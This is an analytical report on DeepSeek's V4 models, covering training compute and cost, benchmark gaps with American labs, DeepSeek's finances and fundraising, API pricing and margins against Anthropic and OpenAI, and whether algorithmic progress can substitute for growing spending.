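V4's report, unlike V3's, gives no GPU hours or cost in its abstract or introduction, and its table of contents has no heading for them. The $15.7 million estimate therefore assumes that DeepSeek ran its chips as efficiently as it did for V3. At 15% utilisation, the low end of Denain and Wu's range, V4 Pro's pretraining would have cost about $36 million. That is still less than a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released more than a year earlier.

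Post-training probably grew much more than pretraining. DeepSeek used fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning to train a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics, coding or following instructions. It then trained a single model to imitate all the experts, by having it write its own answers and moving its choice of each token closer to what they would have chosen. V3's post-training took only 5,000 GPU hours by DeepSeek's count, and a process with this many models must have taken far more.

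DeepSeek also put a lot of work into making V4 cheap to run on long texts. In some layers, the model merges the stored information for several neighbouring tokens into one summary and uses only the most relevant summaries. In others, it merges many more tokens into each summary and uses all the summaries. With a million tokens of text, V4 Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and a tenth of the memory for stored information.

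The compute DeepSeek uses for training has grown more slowly than that of the leading laboratories. It tripled in the 16 months between V3 and V4, or grew about 2.3-fold a year, while Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. At that rate, V4 would have used more than eight times as much compute as V3.

### How far behind is V4?

DeepSeek judged that V4 Pro trailed the best models by three to six months in reasoning. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put the overall gap at about eight months, though the gap varied a great deal across the nine benchmarks it used. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025.

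| Test | V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (programming, unpublished) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

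V4 Pro is close to the frontier in mathematics and science but well behind on the last three tests, which DeepSeek's report leaves out. Two of those tests use private problems, so a developer can't train on them, even by accident. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it is less likely to have picked tests that would make V4 look bad.

CAISI combined the scores using a statistical method from school testing. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and sets the chance of success at 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ)). It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best match all the results. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times V4 Pro's. GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

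CAISI concluded that the American lead was growing. The Decoder noted that CAISI, as a government body, probably has a political agenda, and that an index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant gap. As of the spring, neither measurement showed DeepSeek catching up.

The finished version of V4 Pro came closer that August. It scored 59.7 on an index of professional tasks from the data company Surge AI, up from 49.1 for the April preview. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 66.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 66.7. DeepSeek's gap with Fable 5 had shrunk from about 18 points to 7, though a gap on one company's index can't be converted into a lag in months.

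Liang Wenfeng apparently takes a gloomier view. In July 2026, minutes of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors leaked online, though neither he nor DeepSeek has confirmed them. According to Zhang Yushuo's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, the minutes describe DeepSeek as 12 to 18 months behind the American leaders, with about a twentieth of their computing power. A company has a reason to stress such a gap when it is asking investors for money to buy chips, and to play it down when it is launching a model.

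Liang's two numbers are consistent. In the simple model of leaders and followers, where the cost of a given capability falls fourfold a year and leaders' spending grows 2.5-fold, a follower with a twentieth of the leader's budget is about 16 months behind. If leaders' spending grows 3.5-fold, the lag is about 14 months. If CAISI's figure of eight months is right, DeepSeek was getting three to four times as much out of its computing as the model predicts. Better methods, the use of rivals' outputs, or an error in the one-twentieth figure, which Liang must have guessed, could explain the difference.

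### Eleven billion yuan in seven months

In August 2026, The Information's *DeepSeek's Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* gave the first detailed account of DeepSeek's finances, citing two people with knowledge of them. Zhang Yaqi (2026) summarised the figures for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn in *DeepSeek's Seven-Month Revenue Reaches 475 Million Yuan*.

| | 2025 | January to July 2026 |
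|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About 47 million yuan | 475 million yuan ($71 million) |
| Net loss | 935 million yuan | 715 million yuan ($106 million) |
| Spending on AI infrastructure | 1.2 billion yuan | 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) |

The 2025 revenue figure is a tenth of the 2026 figure, based on The Information's description of the increase. Infrastructure spending covers renting servers and buying chips and other equipment. It rose almost 16-fold, from 100 million yuan a month to about 1.6 billion.

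DeepSeek's sales were also growing quickly. The Standard cites an earlier report that annualised revenue had reached $400 million to $500 million. That is at least $33 million a month, almost half of DeepSeek's total revenue since January. Both reports can be right only if most of the revenue came at the end of the period.

### Why was the loss so much smaller than the spending?

A company that buys a server pays for it at once but spreads the recorded cost over the server's expected life. If a laboratory pays 6 billion yuan on 1 June for servers that it expects to last five years, it records an expense of 100 million yuan a month. Its accounts to the end of July show a cost of 200 million yuan, although it has already paid all 6 billion. Deposits on undelivered chips and rent paid in advance also don't count as expenses yet.

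DeepSeek's figures imply that nearly all its infrastructure spending was of this kind. A company's expenses equal its revenue plus its loss, if it has no other income, which for DeepSeek gives about 1.19 billion yuan. Even if every yuan of that had gone on infrastructure, 9.8 billion of the 11 billion would still not have reached the accounts. Had DeepSeek spent the money on rented chips that it had already used, it would have lost more than 10 billion yuan. (Investment gains or subsidies could have hidden some further expenses, but hardly on that scale.)

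The 9.8 billion yuan will show up in later expenses. Spread over five years, it adds about 2 billion yuan a year, more than twice DeepSeek's loss for 2025. The narrower loss in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that DeepSeek has found a cheap way to operate. If revenue is running at $400 million a year or more (about 2.7 billion yuan), it could cover that charge but would leave little for electricity, salaries and the next purchase of chips.

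### Did DeepSeek ever have $1.6 billion of servers?

By coincidence, DeepSeek's infrastructure spending in those seven months roughly equals SemiAnalysis's estimate of what its servers had cost by January 2025. The new figures can't directly confirm or refute that estimate because they cover only spending in 2025. They exclude both earlier purchases, including the 10,000 A100s from 2021, and any chips that High-Flyer owned and let DeepSeek use.

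DeepSeek's 2025 spending makes SemiAnalysis's estimate of $1.6 billion in servers harder to believe if it refers to DeepSeek alone. Servers worth that much that last four years lose $400 million of their value each year, but DeepSeek's total expenses in 2025 were about 980 million yuan, or $146 million. SemiAnalysis also counted 30,000 H20 chips, which it described as orders. Even at $10,000 each, those would cost $300 million, while DeepSeek's infrastructure spending for 2025 was about $180 million. So either High-Flyer paid for most of the hardware, or DeepSeek had much less of it than SemiAnalysis thought.

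The leaked minutes suggest that DeepSeek has spent less. According to them, it had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. It would therefore have had fewer than 10,000 until the spring of 2026, whereas SemiAnalysis had counted 20,000 H100s and H800s alone by the start of 2025. The smaller number would still have been enough for V4, because pretraining V4 Pro at V3's training speed takes about 7.9 million GPU hours, or 41 days on 8,000 chips.

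Twenty thousand chips also seem too few for 11 billion yuan. At about $32,000 per chip, the average in SemiAnalysis's estimate, they would cost $640 million. The other $1 billion may have gone to deposits, prepaid rent or higher prices for scarce hardware, but none of the reports breaks down the spending.

### Twenty-two billion dollars from investors

Until 2026, DeepSeek relied on High-Flyer for funding. Its first outside funding round raised more than 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026). Liang personally put in 20 billion yuan, the internet company Tencent 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion and a state fund for the AI industry about 1 billion. The terms left Liang in control, and the round valued DeepSeek at more than $50 billion.

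DeepSeek began raising a second round almost immediately, aiming for another 50 billion yuan. Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that the company told investors in late July it was suspending the deal, days after the remarks attributed to Liang went viral. Talks had resumed by late August, and the round closed in October at $15 billion, nearly double the original target, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Gonzalez (2026), in *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B*, adds that DeepSeek raised the target twice. The investor research site Sacra puts the round at $15.9 billion, at a valuation of $90 billion.

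The next step is a stock-market listing in Shanghai. According to the Chinese financial site Jinrongjie, DeepSeek has brought in CITIC Securities, which as of 9 September was examining its books but had not signed a formal agreement to prepare the listing. In July, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Reportedly Preparing an IPO* described a plan to finish the accounts by the end of December, file around the turn of the year and list in 2027.

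DeepSeek wants the money from its second round mainly for computing infrastructure, model development and staff, according to Jinrongjie's *IPO News* (2026). ByteDance and Xiaomi had hired away some of its researchers, and in September DeepSeek announced plans to add 150 people to its workforce of about 300. But even very high salaries for 450 people would use only a small part of $15 billion.

China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $7.4 Billion Funding Round* (2026) reports that DeepSeek intends to add about a gigawatt of computing capacity. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts once its share of the server, network and cooling is included, so a gigawatt would run about 700,000 of them. At $32,000 each, they would cost around $22 billion, as much as DeepSeek raised in both rounds combined. Newer chips do more work per watt and their price would differ, but a company planning on this scale no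 longer expects to rely on efficiency alone.

The fundraising weakens the efficiency claim in one respect, because DeepSeek has the best record of cheap training runs and has still decided that it needs far more capital. Its founder has committed about $3 billion of his own money.

### Was money or chips the constraint?

In 2024 Liang said that DeepSeek's problem was the American restrictions on chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's later spending mostly supports this for 2025. If Liang could invest 20 billion yuan in 2026, he could presumably have found more than 1.2 billion for infrastructure the year before. Either DeepSeek couldn't get the chips it wanted or it didn't yet want many more.

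According to Zhang Yushuo's account of the minutes, by 2026 Liang was attributing the gap with American companies to "differences in computing power resources", which he traced to both export controls and China's lower investment. In the same minutes, he estimated that the largest models now use about 800 billion parameters per token, and said DeepSeek couldn't train one even if it spent all its new funding on computing.

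That last statement is hard to reconcile with the cost of a final run. A model with 800 billion active parameters, trained on as much text as V4 Pro, would take about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At V3's cost per operation, that is about $260 million, or 3.5% of the first round. If the final run were only a tenth of all research computing, as at OpenAI in 2024, the total would be $2.6 billion. Liang may have been thinking of much more training data or reinforcement learning, or of the cost of serving such a large model afterwards. The 800 billion figure is also a guess about companies that don't publish the sizes of their models.

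The shortage of hardware is easier to document. The minutes describe Huawei's newest systems, the domestic alternative to Nvidia's banned chips, as comparable in performance and price, and production capacity as the main bottleneck. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that Huawei allotted DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, fewer than the larger internet companies received. Liang reportedly told investors that those companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", and that DeepSeek bought from Huawei mainly to support a domestic industry.

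If that remark is genuine, the two constraints are hard to separate. A company with enough money can pay a premium for smuggled chips, rent computing abroad or put down a large deposit to move up Huawei's queue. Export controls then act partly as a price increase, so a laboratory needs more capital to do the same work. This would also explain why DeepSeek went to investors, since money would be of little use if it could not buy more chips.

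Training data raises the same problem. In a translated transcript in The Low Down, a newsletter from the consultancy Momentum Works, Liang says that DeepSeek can't afford as much expert data labelling as its American rivals and that half of its core researchers are doing the work themselves. Two questions later, Liang says that the bottleneck in labelling is time and that DeepSeek has enough capital to expand at full speed. These statements may both be true, one before the first funding round and the other after it, but they don't settle how much money DeepSeek needs. Liang also says that DeepSeek's search for models that keep learning after training needs few chips, only ideas, but sees no limit yet to what larger language models can do.

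### Is the money for research or for users?

A laboratory that becomes popular needs chips to serve its users, even if its research stays cheap. If DeepSeek spent most of its new capital on those chips, that spending would be weak evidence of what it costs to reach the frontier.

Demand has grown. Sacra reports that weekly use of DeepSeek's models on the OpenRouter marketplace rose from 0.31 trillion tokens in early January 2026 to 10.5 trillion in late July. One H800 in DeepSeek's own service generated about 1,850 tokens a second with its earlier models, so generating 10.5 trillion tokens a week would take about 9,400 H800s running continuously. DeepSeek needs fewer than that for this traffic, because many of the tokens are users' input, which takes less work to process, and because other companies also host its open models. But people also use DeepSeek's models outside OpenRouter.

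DeepSeek's accounts provide another estimate. Its gross margin of 44.6% means that supplying customers cost about 263 million yuan, or $39 million, from January to July. At $2 per GPU hour, that would pay for about 3,800 chips running continuously. Its other expenses, which include research and salaries, came to roughly 930 million yuan, about three and a half times the cost of supplying customers. On these figures, research was by far the larger activity. This fits ChinaTalk's reading of the minutes, that Liang wants the vast majority of resources to go into more capable models.

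But the seven-month average doesn't show how quickly this was changing. If almost half of the revenue came in July, and costs rose in proportion, serving customers that month took the equivalent of about 12,000 chips, more than half of the 20,000 in the minutes. So by the summer, serving users may have taken as much of DeepSeek's computing power as research did, and DeepSeek will spend part of the billions it has raised since on serving them.

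DeepSeek can use the same chips to serve users by day and run experiments at night, so it doesn't have to divide them between the two in advance. Liang described selling access to the models as a fallback that could support a listed company if technical progress stopped. Until then, according to the transcript, the first purpose of each new model is to help DeepSeek build the next one.

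## Do cheap imitators make the next frontier model harder to finance?

Cheap imitators could make the next frontier model harder to finance, but by late 2026 they had not. A laboratory earns back what it spent on a model mainly while customers have no cheaper equivalent. Fast imitation shortens that period and gives investors a reason not to fund the next, more expensive model. In April 2026 DeepSeek launched V4 Pro at about a seventh of Anthropic's price for output. Yet Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year, and in November investors bought about $81 billion of its shares.

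### The payback argument

The argument has five steps:

1. A developer pays for a model before it can sell it. It has to recover the cost from gross profit, which is revenue minus the cost of running the model for users.
2. While no rival has an equal model, the developer can charge well above that running cost.
3. A follower matches the model for much less money. If it publishes the weights, any company with suitable chips can sell the same model without having paid to develop it, and these sellers compete until the price is close to the running cost.
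4. The leader has to cut its own price, and its gross profit collapses before it has recovered the development cost.
5. The next model costs more than the last. Investors who expect the same thing to happen again refuse to pay for it.

If this is right, cheap replication lets more laboratories afford any capability that already exists, as the efficiency claim predicts, but makes it harder to raise money for capabilities that nobody has yet. Access to capital would then limit frontier development more than before.

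A hypothetical laboratory spends $8 billion developing a model. Its monthly gross profit from the model is $800 million while the model leads and $80 million once followers catch up.

| | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Gross profit during the lead | $4.8 billion | $9.6 billion |
| Gross profit in the year after | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Result after the $8 billion cost | Loss of $2.2 billion | Profit of $2.6 billion |

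The laboratory breaks even if its lead lasts just under nine months. If the next model costs $20 billion, a laboratory that had a 12-month lead has earned $10.6 billion and needs another $9.4 billion from investors. After a 6-month lead, it needs $14.2 billion and must raise it from investors who have just lost more than a quarter of their money.

Even a company whose models are profitable needs outside capital, because the next model costs more than the current one's profits can cover. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has used this to explain why AI companies report losses. According to Dubach's (2025) summary of the argument in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, a $100 million training run that brings in $200 million is a good investment on its own, but the company still loses money that year if it is already paying for a much larger run. Dubach adds that the reasoning fails if open models catch up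 within months.

### GPT-5 had four months

Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, tested Amodei's reasoning on GPT-5, OpenAI's main model from August to December 2025. OpenAI doesn't publish results for each model, so they estimated revenue and costs for all its products over those four months. Revenue was about $6 billion and the computing to serve users cost about $4 billion, which left about $2 billion. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. At that rate, half a billion dollars a month, it would have needed about ten months to earn back the $5 billion.

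The $5 billion is only a rough measure of what GPT-5 cost, since some of that research will also improve later models and some earlier research contributed to GPT-5. OpenAI also spent 40 to 50% of its serving budget on free users. Without that expense, gross profit would have been as much as $4 billion, still too little to cover the $5 billion.

GPT-5 therefore supports the first half of the argument, that a model can lose its lead before it recoups its costs, but not the claim that cheap imitators are the cause. Sevilla and colleagues attribute GPT-5's short life to competition from Google, whose Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. Google is another leading developer with an enormous budget, and such companies would leave one another less time to recoup their costs even if DeepSeek did not exist.

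### V4's prices

V4 was a better test of the imitator's effect because it had open weights and trailed the frontier by only months. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* lists what developers paid per million tokens in April 2026.

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.14 | $0.28 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.74 | $3.48 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $15 |
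| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 | $5 | $25 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | $5 | $30 |

GPT-5.5 cost almost nine times as much as V4 Pro for output, but only about three times as much for input. Many jobs use far more input than output. With ten input tokens for each output token, both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 cost less than four times as much as V4 Pro.

Gordon (2026) reported in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised prices and limited customers' use because demand was growing so fast. The leaders' prices were therefore not falling towards V4's.

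In May, DeepSeek made a 75% discount on V4 Pro permanent, which cut the output price to $0.87 and, according to Jiang (2026) in *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*, set off a price war. By the end of June, it was planning to charge about twice as much at busy times. In August, it announced a larger increase, to $3.96 at peak hours and $1.98 at other times. DeepSeek said it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably", according to Rai (2026) in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*.

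The increase was smaller than it sounded. *DeepSeek No Longer Dirt Cheap?*, an article by Liu Xiaojie (2026) for the Chinese business site Yicai, gives the peak hours as 9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 in Beijing. A customer whose use is spread evenly over the day pays about $2.56 on average, a quarter less than at V4's launch. Office hours in the United States fall entirely in the off-peak period, when V4 Pro's output cost $1.98, less than a twelfth of the $25 then charged for Claude Opus 5's.

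The change raised costs more for agents, programs that carry out long tasks by calling a model repeatedly. An agent resends much of the same text at each step, and DeepSeek bills input it has recently processed at a low rate. That rate rose twelvefold at peak hours. One developer told Yicai that V4 Pro now cost as much as comparable models and was no longer good value.

### Efficiency or subsidy?

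PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value Not Price* (2026) points out that a price list can't show whether a low price comes from low costs or from a seller willing to lose money. Reported gross margins, which Zhang Yaqi collected for all three companies, help distinguish the two.

| | Period | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, sales to developers | January to July 2026 | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek, whole company | January to July 2026 | 44.6% |
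| OpenAI | First quarter of 2026 | 39% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 40% |
| Anthropic | 2026, expected | 63% |

The 82.9% figure covers only DeepSeek's API, which developers use to connect their own software to its models. Its rivals' figures cover whole companies. Measured the same way, DeepSeek's profitability is close to OpenAI's and below Anthropic's, although the 82.9% makes it look far higher than its rivals'. The API accounted for at most 31% of DeepSeek's serving costs, and most of the rest probably went to its free chatbot.

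The API margin is still good evidence that DeepSeek was not selling V4 at a loss. Any tokens sold at cost could have made up at most 17% of API revenue, because a larger share would have made an overall margin of 82.9% impossible. So DeepSeek made money on V4 Pro even at the discounted price, unless the model brought in less than about a sixth of that revenue.

Other sellers' prices also suggest that $3.48 probably covers the cost of serving V4 Pro. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that independent hosting companies were selling the model at about its launch price. These companies have no model of their own to promote and little reason to run V4 Pro at a loss. DeepSeek may be able to charge less because it handles more requests at once. A chip can read a model's parameters from memory once and use them for many requests, which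 lowers the cost of each token.

V4 also costs less to run because it is smaller than the leaders' models, at least in active parameters. One reply to the LessWrong post estimated that the biggest frontier models use 10 to 20 times as many parameters per token and handle a half to a fifth as many requests at once, so each output token costs 20 to 100 times as much. The estimate relies partly on rumoured model sizes, but the leaders' margins also suggest that their models cost more to run. If Anthropic could serve a million output tokens for $3.48 and sell them for $25, its margin on them would be 86%, well above the 63% it expected overall.

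In a broader sense, all developers' prices are subsidised. DeepSeek's revenue does not cover its research, so investors and its parent company have paid for part of V4. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) similarly compares the American laboratories to ride-hailing companies that used venture capital to keep fares low, and predicts that shareholders will demand wider margins once the laboratories are public.

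### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic sells expensive models mainly to businesses, so it should have been among the first to suffer if cheap imitators were taking the leaders' profits. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports the results from the company's updated prospectus.

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
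| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | Profit of $974 million | Loss of $567 million |

Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Its quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from 144% to 47%. Anthropic said that cheaper new versions and contractual discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. That lowered its growth by about five percentage points.

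The operating loss had little to do with imitators. Anthropic blamed it mainly on computing bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. A company losing customers to cheap models would be unlikely to pay extra for more chips. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), these short-term deals came to $5 billion. Without a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

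Anthropic's sales have also overtaken its computing costs. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, calculates that the company took in about 40 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, including computing for new models. Using Epoch AI's figure of nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, that falls to about $1.70. This is much better than the payback argument would lead us to expect for a company with followers months behind it, though the second quarter of 2026 was Anthropic's only profitable quarter in seven.

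The risk comes from Anthropic's spending commitments, which totaled $895.4 billion at the end of September, mostly for computing and infrastructure. MarketWatch reports that $69.8 billion is due within a year and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. The $69.8 billion is about what Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. After that first year, payments average about $116 billion a year through 2030.

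Anthropic can't easily get out of these contracts if a follower catches up. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that 70% of the $630 billion in deals itemised in the original prospectus could not be cancelled. Anthropic owes that money whatever its revenue turns out to be, which is the payback problem on a far larger scale than in the example.

### Did investors refuse?

In July, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) wrote in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* that OpenAI's reported decision to delay its stock-market listing until 2027 had led people to question whether the laboratories could keep raising money. In August, Rai linked this worry directly to DeepSeek, whose prices had prompted talk of a "death zone" for models that were more expensive or less capable. According to Morningstar, technology shares fell at the end of October after weak results from Intel and Amazon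 added to investors' worries about AI spending.

Investors still bought Anthropic's shares. The Associated Press reported that the company went public on 19 November in the largest offering on record, selling 980 million shares at $83 each. The shares rose 17% on the first day, which valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion. That implies a valuation of about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, the bottom of the range MarketWatch had reported beforehand. Fortune reported in December that the shares had dropped below $83 within a week, then recovered to about 45% above the offer price. Anthropic had also raised $65 billion privately in May.

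So investors were still willing to finance a leader almost two years after V3. Their doubts in the autumn were mostly about the size of the commitments and uncertain future revenue. Cheap imitators are one reason for that uncertainty, and competition from other leaders is another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, linked the slower third quarter to a period when Anthropic's models did less well against its rivals' and OpenAI's Astra was impressing people. If that is right, customers will leave a laboratory that stops offering the best model.

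### Why customers pay more

Tully reports that by September Anthropic had 11,900 customers each worth more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 a year earlier. DeepSeek took in about $10 million a month in the first seven months of 2026, while Anthropic averaged $3.7 billion a month over the first nine months. DeepSeek's revenue understates its influence because other companies also sell its models, but the difference is still enormous.

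One reason is that small differences in reliability matter a lot in long tasks. Suppose a job takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets 99% of steps right finishes 61% of such jobs, and one that gets 97% right finishes 22%. If the better model costs $7 per attempt and the cheaper one $1, and each failure also wastes $20 of an employee's time, a finished job costs about $25 with the better model and $76 with the cheaper one. V4 Pro had this kind of weakness at launch, when CAISI found it close to GPT-5.5 in mathematics but far behind on unpublished programming tasks.

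Customers may also find it hard to switch. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of 6 to 12 months but that switching costs last longer. It credits Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with 54% of the business market for AI coding, and says companies have built it into the systems they use to test and release software. Dubach argues instead, in *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, that changing models means changing two lines of code. DeepSeek has made switching easier by accepting requests in OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats. According to The Decoder, V4 even works inside Claude Code, so a company could keep Anthropic's tool and stop paying for its model. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage charges, which customers can reduce at any time.

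Distrust of Chinese companies protects the American leaders to some extent, and new laws might too. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) describes warnings in Anthropic's prospectus that Washington could restrict AI companies' dealings with China and that Beijing could limit access to American models in return. Such restrictions would protect each side's developers at home but shrink their foreign market. Open weights remove some of this protection, since an American business can run V4 on its own servers without sending DeepSeek any data.

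For easier work, the cheaper model is the better value. If both models in the example finished 95% of jobs, a finished job would cost about $8.40 with the better model and $2.10 with the cheaper one. As followers keep improving, their models become good enough for more kinds of work, and a leader has to earn its premium from tasks that only its newest model can do. Brookhart and colleagues expect Anthropic to use its margins to pay for better models and extend its lead. That works only as long as customers keep finding valuable uses for the improvement.

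### What if the money stopped?

The LessWrong post argues that short leads threaten individual companies but can't threaten the industry as a whole. If nobody could afford the next generation, companies would keep selling the current one and eventually earn enough to pay for slower improvements. According to one reply, a company with a 50% gross margin that spends half its computing budget on serving customers earns enough to pay for the other half, which it can use for research. It runs short only if it wants, say, three times as much computing the next year.

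This depends on keeping the 50% margin. If an open model is as good, competition can push the margin towards zero and leave nothing for research. But a halt in investment would also hurt followers, who need money for their own training runs and often learn from what the leaders release. If the halt slowed them enough to extend the invented laboratory's lead from 6 months to 12, the same $8 billion model would make a profit, and investors would have a reason to return.

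## Can better algorithms replace ever-larger spending?

Better algorithms can replace some of the growth in spending, but probably not all of it. If spending stopped growing and methods kept improving at their usual rate, frontier models would improve at about half their recent pace. Progress could slow further because some methods help only in large training runs and researchers need computing power to find new ones. Nobody outside the leading laboratories can yet measure how much either effect matters there.

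### The frontier with flat spending

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and physical compute is spending multiplied by what a dollar buys. The yearly growth rates therefore multiply too:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar × growth in efficiency

Epoch AI's rates for frontier training imply that spending grows about 3.4-fold a year and compute per dollar grows 1.49-fold. If algorithmic efficiency also grows 2.7-fold a year, which is an older estimate, effective compute grows about 13.7-fold a year. If spending stayed flat, effective compute would grow only fourfold a year.

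Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so each tenfold increase brings a similar improvement. On that assumption, the frontier would keep 53% of its pace (log 4.0 ÷ log 13.7), so a year's progress would take nearly two years.

To make up for the missing growth in spending and keep the full pace, efficiency would have to grow about 9.2-fold a year instead of 2.7-fold. The present rate is uncertain, but the required rate would be 3.4 times the present one in any case. If methods already improve tenfold a year, they would need to improve 34-fold. But the frontier would then depend less on money, and would keep 69% of its pace even without faster gains in efficiency.

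This arithmetic assumes that efficiency improves every year regardless of how much laboratories spend. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes two ways this could be wrong. Too little computing power for experiments could slow the discovery of better methods, and too little for training could limit what those methods achieve.

### Some methods pay off only at scale

Sanderson and colleagues divide algorithmic improvements into two kinds. Compute-independent methods save a similar proportion of computing in runs of any size. Compute-dependent methods help in large runs but have little effect in small ones, or even do harm.

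To test this, they trained small versions of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, with and without particular methods. They divided the number of training steps the ordinary model needed to reach a given error by the number the modified model needed. A result of 2 means the method halved the computing needed, and a result below 1 means the method increased it.

| Method | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million parameters |
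|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps values inside the network in a steady range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode how far apart tokens are) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with a faster way of computing attention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (heads share stored information) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (tokens draw on only some earlier tokens) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The first two methods helped at both sizes, as expected of compute-independent methods, although the gains shrank as the model grew. The last two hurt the smaller model and were roughly neutral in the larger one. Their reported gains in the larger model may be understated, because it ended with a lower error with either method than without it, which should mean a gain of at least 1 by the paper's definition. The models were tiny, and the researchers stopped training after about a twelfth of the usual number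 of steps and did not test a mixture of experts.

For larger models, they relied on published results, in which compute-dependent methods produced the biggest gains. They credited the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with a gain of 20 to 50 times, and rotary embeddings with a gain of about 1.7 times.

Sanderson and colleagues take V3 as a sign that capabilities could keep rising even if computing stopped growing. Yet they class the mixture of experts, which saved V3 the most computing, as compute-dependent. The two claims are consistent if the fixed budget is large. A laboratory limited to Meta's 2024 budget could have adopted V3's design and gained a great deal. Flat spending at the frontier would rule out only methods that need larger runs than today's, and nobody knows how many such methods exist.

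### How much past progress depended on growing budgets?

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues removed modern components from a small Transformer one at a time. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from the LSTM, the design that Transformers replaced, they improved it by a factor of 7.9, compared with 21.7 if the separate gains are multiplied.

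They then trained Transformers and LSTMs of various sizes, all with fewer than 30 million parameters. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a fairly high error, but 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the two curves to a typical notable model of 2023, trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, they estimated three gains:

- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers
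- 3.7-fold from a better balance between model size and amount of text
- 2.6-fold from the other improvements they counted

The gains multiply to about 3,360. The first two grow with the size of the run and make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Much of the apparent steady improvement in algorithms may therefore come from spending more and more on a design from 2017.

The measured rate of progress also depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. If a laboratory trained ever-larger mixture-of-experts models and changed nothing else, its efficiency would appear to grow by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but would stay at twice that of dense Transformers.

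*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier paper by Ho and colleagues, reached a different conclusion. It fitted formulas to the results of published models and found little sign that better methods changed how performance scales with computing. But newer models also tend to be larger, which makes the effects of time and size hard to separate in such data. Gundlach and colleagues avoided that problem by running experiments, though they had to extrapolate very far from small models. Their total is sensitive to the slope of the LSTM curve, and they did not test improvements in data.

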